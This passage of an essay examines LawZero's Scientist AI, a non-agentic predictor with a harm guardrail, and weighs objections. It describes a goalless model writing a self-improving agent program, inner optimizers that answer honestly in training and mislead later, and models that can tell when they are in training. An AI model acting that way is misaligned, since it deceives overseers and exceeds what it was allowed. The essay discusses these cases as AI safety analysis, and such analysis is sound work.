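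3. If the probability is above a limit that people have set, software blocks the action.

The guardrail would also check Scientist AI's own answers. The 2026 design compares the odds of harm when the system gives an answer and when it stays silent. It withholds the answer if giving it would raise the logarithm of the odds too much.

Small risks can accumulate, as they do when a quantilizer makes many choices. If each of 1,000 answers raised the logarithm of the odds of a disaster by 0.01 and the increases added up, the chance of that disaster would rise from one in a million to about one in 46. Bengio and colleagues recognize this and say that anyone deploying the system must also show that the total risk stays acceptable.

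### What LawZero has produced

In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit that develops Scientist AI. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reports that LawZero had $30 million and more than a dozen researchers, and planned to start from open-source models. In August, LawZero (2025) announced a grant from the Gates Foundation. Its main publication since then is the 2026 safety case. It has also published a non-technical overview and experiments on existing language models.

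LawZero has not published a working version of the long-term Scientist AI. The safety case describes what converting text into records of claims must achieve, but gives no complete method for doing it. It also assumes that a system trained mostly on who said what will learn to answer questions about what is true, even in subjects with few direct measurements. That may well work for chemistry, which has plenty of measurements, but it is harder to be confident that it will work for questions about a politician's intentions.

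### Heavily optimized, but not an agent

If LawZero succeeds, Scientist AI will have undergone optimization at least as broad as a language model's, since it must estimate whether statements on any subject are true. The optimization will also be strong, because almost no randomly chosen network could make such estimates.

A working Scientist AI would be consistent with Yudkowsky's thesis that powerful agents will be highly optimized, because he didn't claim that all highly optimized systems will be agents. But it would show that the amount of optimization behind a system doesn't determine how dangerous it is. Two networks could receive equally strong and general training, one to give accurate probabilities and the other to get results, and only the second would learn to steer events. Limits on the strength of training would then not address the more important difference, which is what the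 training rewards.

A base model is a partial example of a predictor without goals, since next-token prediction doesn't directly reward it for influencing anything. But it learns to write as people do, including people with plans. Scientist AI is supposed to treat those plans as facts about the people who have them.

### Dangerous answers from a system that wants nothing

A system with no goals can still give an answer that creates an agent. The essay *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022) describes a hypothetical, very capable language model with no wants and no memory between questions. Its owner asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests buying them online. When the owner asks for a better way, it writes a short program that prompts copies of the model for ideas and for code to carry out each one, then runs all the code.

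That program is a simple agent, because it has an aim and keeps trying ways to achieve it. In the story, the owner reads the code and doesn't run it. If he had run it, some copies might have detected that their work was badly coordinated and written programs to organize it, until the whole collection was improving itself. This could have happened without the model having that goal, because the model was good at finding effective answers, and building an agent is an effective way to get paperclips.

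The owner's caution was the only safeguard in the story, and it looks weaker now than in 2022. Today's harnesses run a model's commands automatically, often thousands that no one has read first.

Scientist AI differs from the model in the story because its inference machine rates statements instead of writing whatever seems most helpful. A person or another program has to propose the plan. But a program could propose a million plans, have the inference machine rate how likely each is to produce the paperclips, and carry out the best one. That would apply about 20 bits of selection for results, even though the inference machine would have no goal of producing them. An accurate predictor would make this search more powerful, just as a reliable test does for AlphaEvolve.

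Bengio and colleagues accept much of this. They warn that dangers from goals could return if users ask for plans, and that anyone could build an agent by repeatedly asking the predictor what an agent would do, doing it, and reporting the result in the next question. Their remedy is the guardrail, which would refuse to release the paperclip program if it correctly predicted the program's effects. A user who controlled the system could switch the guardrail off, so Bengio and colleagues also call for security and legislation. The 2026 safety case does not cover deliberate misuse or agents built on top of the predictor.

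The paperclip story is therefore a strong objection to the idea that a system is safe because it has no goals, but a weaker objection to a predictor that estimates harm as well as success, if its owners act on both estimates.

### Goals that training might produce by accident

Training might also produce a predictor that has a goal. A network with a goal could answer accurately during training, which would keep its score high, and later give misleading answers when they would advance that goal. Researchers call a goal-seeking process that forms inside a trained network an inner optimizer.

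The 2026 paper's reply is a bound on how often this would happen:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If randomly initialized networks are grouped by their loss, R is the largest share of any one group that is dangerous. C is the most that training can multiply the dangerous share within any group. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that C is small because training never rewards the harm.

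They illustrate this with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 users might take 100 wrong safety judgements per user, or 10,000 in all. If each error occurred in one predictor in 100, independently of the others, only one predictor in 10^20,000 would make all 10,000 errors.

That figure is so small almost entirely because it assumes the errors are independent. A network uses the same weights for every question, so a single false belief, such as that flattery never hurts anyone, could cause all 10,000 errors at once. The chance might then be closer to one in 100. The authors point out that their theorem doesn't require independence and that the figure is only an illustration. But without independence, the example gives little reason to think R is tiny.

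C is also uncertain, because it depends on how trained networks differ from random networks with the same loss. The experiments on the volume hypothesis suggest that training can favor some networks over others for reasons that don't appear in the score. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) concedes that neither R nor C can be calculated directly, and that experiments could show the estimates to be too low but couldn't prove them right. It describes the chance of a dangerous system as extremely small under clearly stated conditions, but those conditions include most of what is in dispute.

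The argument from longer descriptions also has two weaknesses. A system that predicts people needs to model planning, because people plan. Once a network contains that machinery, directing it toward a goal of the network's own might take only a few extra bits. The penalty for length also applies only to the system's explicit theories, while an inner optimizer could form in the weights without appearing in any theory. Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden goal would either show up in the system's written explanations or cause errors that raise the loss. They admit that they haven't fully solved the problem of how to extract what a network has learned.

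Some of LawZero's experiments suggest why this matters. Its researchers disturbed the internal activity of language models with 8 to 32 billion weights while the models read a particular sentence. The models could easily identify the affected sentence, often with perfect accuracy. They could also learn from examples to distinguish random noise from dropout, a training method that switches off parts of a network. A model might therefore be able to tell when it is in training, and an inner optimizer could use that to decide when to behave well. The experiments didn't show any model doing this.

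The training plan removes the most obvious cause of unwanted goals, the reward for results. This is an advantage over training agents on long tasks, which rewards persistence. But the mathematics doesn't yet show that accidental goals would be rare.

### Why agents may win anyway

Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist, proposed in 2011 that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which shows the user the best route and lets them decide whether to take it. He called this "tool AI". Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that agents will be more intelligent than such tools and will outcompete them commercially.

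The commercial argument is that people slow systems down. If a human check takes up half the time of each stock trade, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed of trading. People can also become the weakest part of a system. In chess tournaments that let players consult computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves. By around 2007, victories increasingly came from human mistakes, some as simple as clicking on the wrong square. Customers also usually want a result, such as getting to their destination, rather than advice on how to achieve it.

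Gwern's argument about intelligence is more original. A system can learn more from the same effort if it chooses what to look at, how long to compute, which examples to train on and which experiments to run. For example, a medical trial that adapts to its early results can often stop after a fraction of the patients a fixed trial would need. An agent can also do everything a tool can by not acting, so it should do at least as well once it has enough experience to learn when acting helps.

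But much of what Gwern counts as action doesn't require a goal in the outside world. One of his main examples is attention, which lets a network concentrate on the most relevant parts of its input. Transformers use attention even when they only predict the next token. Choosing what to attend to makes a predictor more accurate without giving it any preference about events.

Bengio and colleagues also propose a way to choose experiments without an agent. The system would favor experiments that are likely to distinguish between theories. When two theories are equally likely, an experiment provides one bit of information if they predict opposite results and none if they predict the same result. The system could estimate this by simulating outcomes under each theory, and people would run the experiment. The system would have no preference for either result. But it would be choosing actions to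 gain information, and Bengio and colleagues warn that a system doing this might tamper with its sources. Under the 2026 rules, the results could only enter a later training run, so learning would also be slower than in a system that updates itself continuously.

As of 2026, Gwern looks right about the market. TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* (2025) describes OpenAI and Google as investing heavily in agents that could serve as virtual employees. Infobae's *Uno de los 'padrinos de la IA' afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reports that Bengio concedes most leading laboratories are still betting on agents, under pressure to make money soon and cut costs.

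Agents already do scientific research, the work for which Bengio thinks they are unnecessary. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) describes a system that carries out computer science research from the first idea to the finished paper. One of its papers passed peer review at a conference workshop. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes systems that design experiments, run them in automated laboratories and use the results to plan the next ones.

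The evidence for Gwern's claim about learning is more mixed. Today's agents got most of their knowledge from pretraining on text they did not choose. This fits his remark that reinforcement learning is a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch but the least bad way to learn to control something complex. An agent that runs experiments also may not retain what it learns from them, since its weights may stay the same. So agents have mostly beaten tools by doing more with what they learned from prediction, rather than by learning more from data they chose.

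A company could still add Scientist AI as a guardrail without giving up its agents. OpenAI already accepts the cost of monitoring its agents. But Bengio told reporters in 2025 that the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it checks, so somebody would have to train a second system on the scale of the leading models. He hoped a demonstration would persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for one. In a later CBS News interview, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he asked companies and governments to stop developing ever more capable AI.
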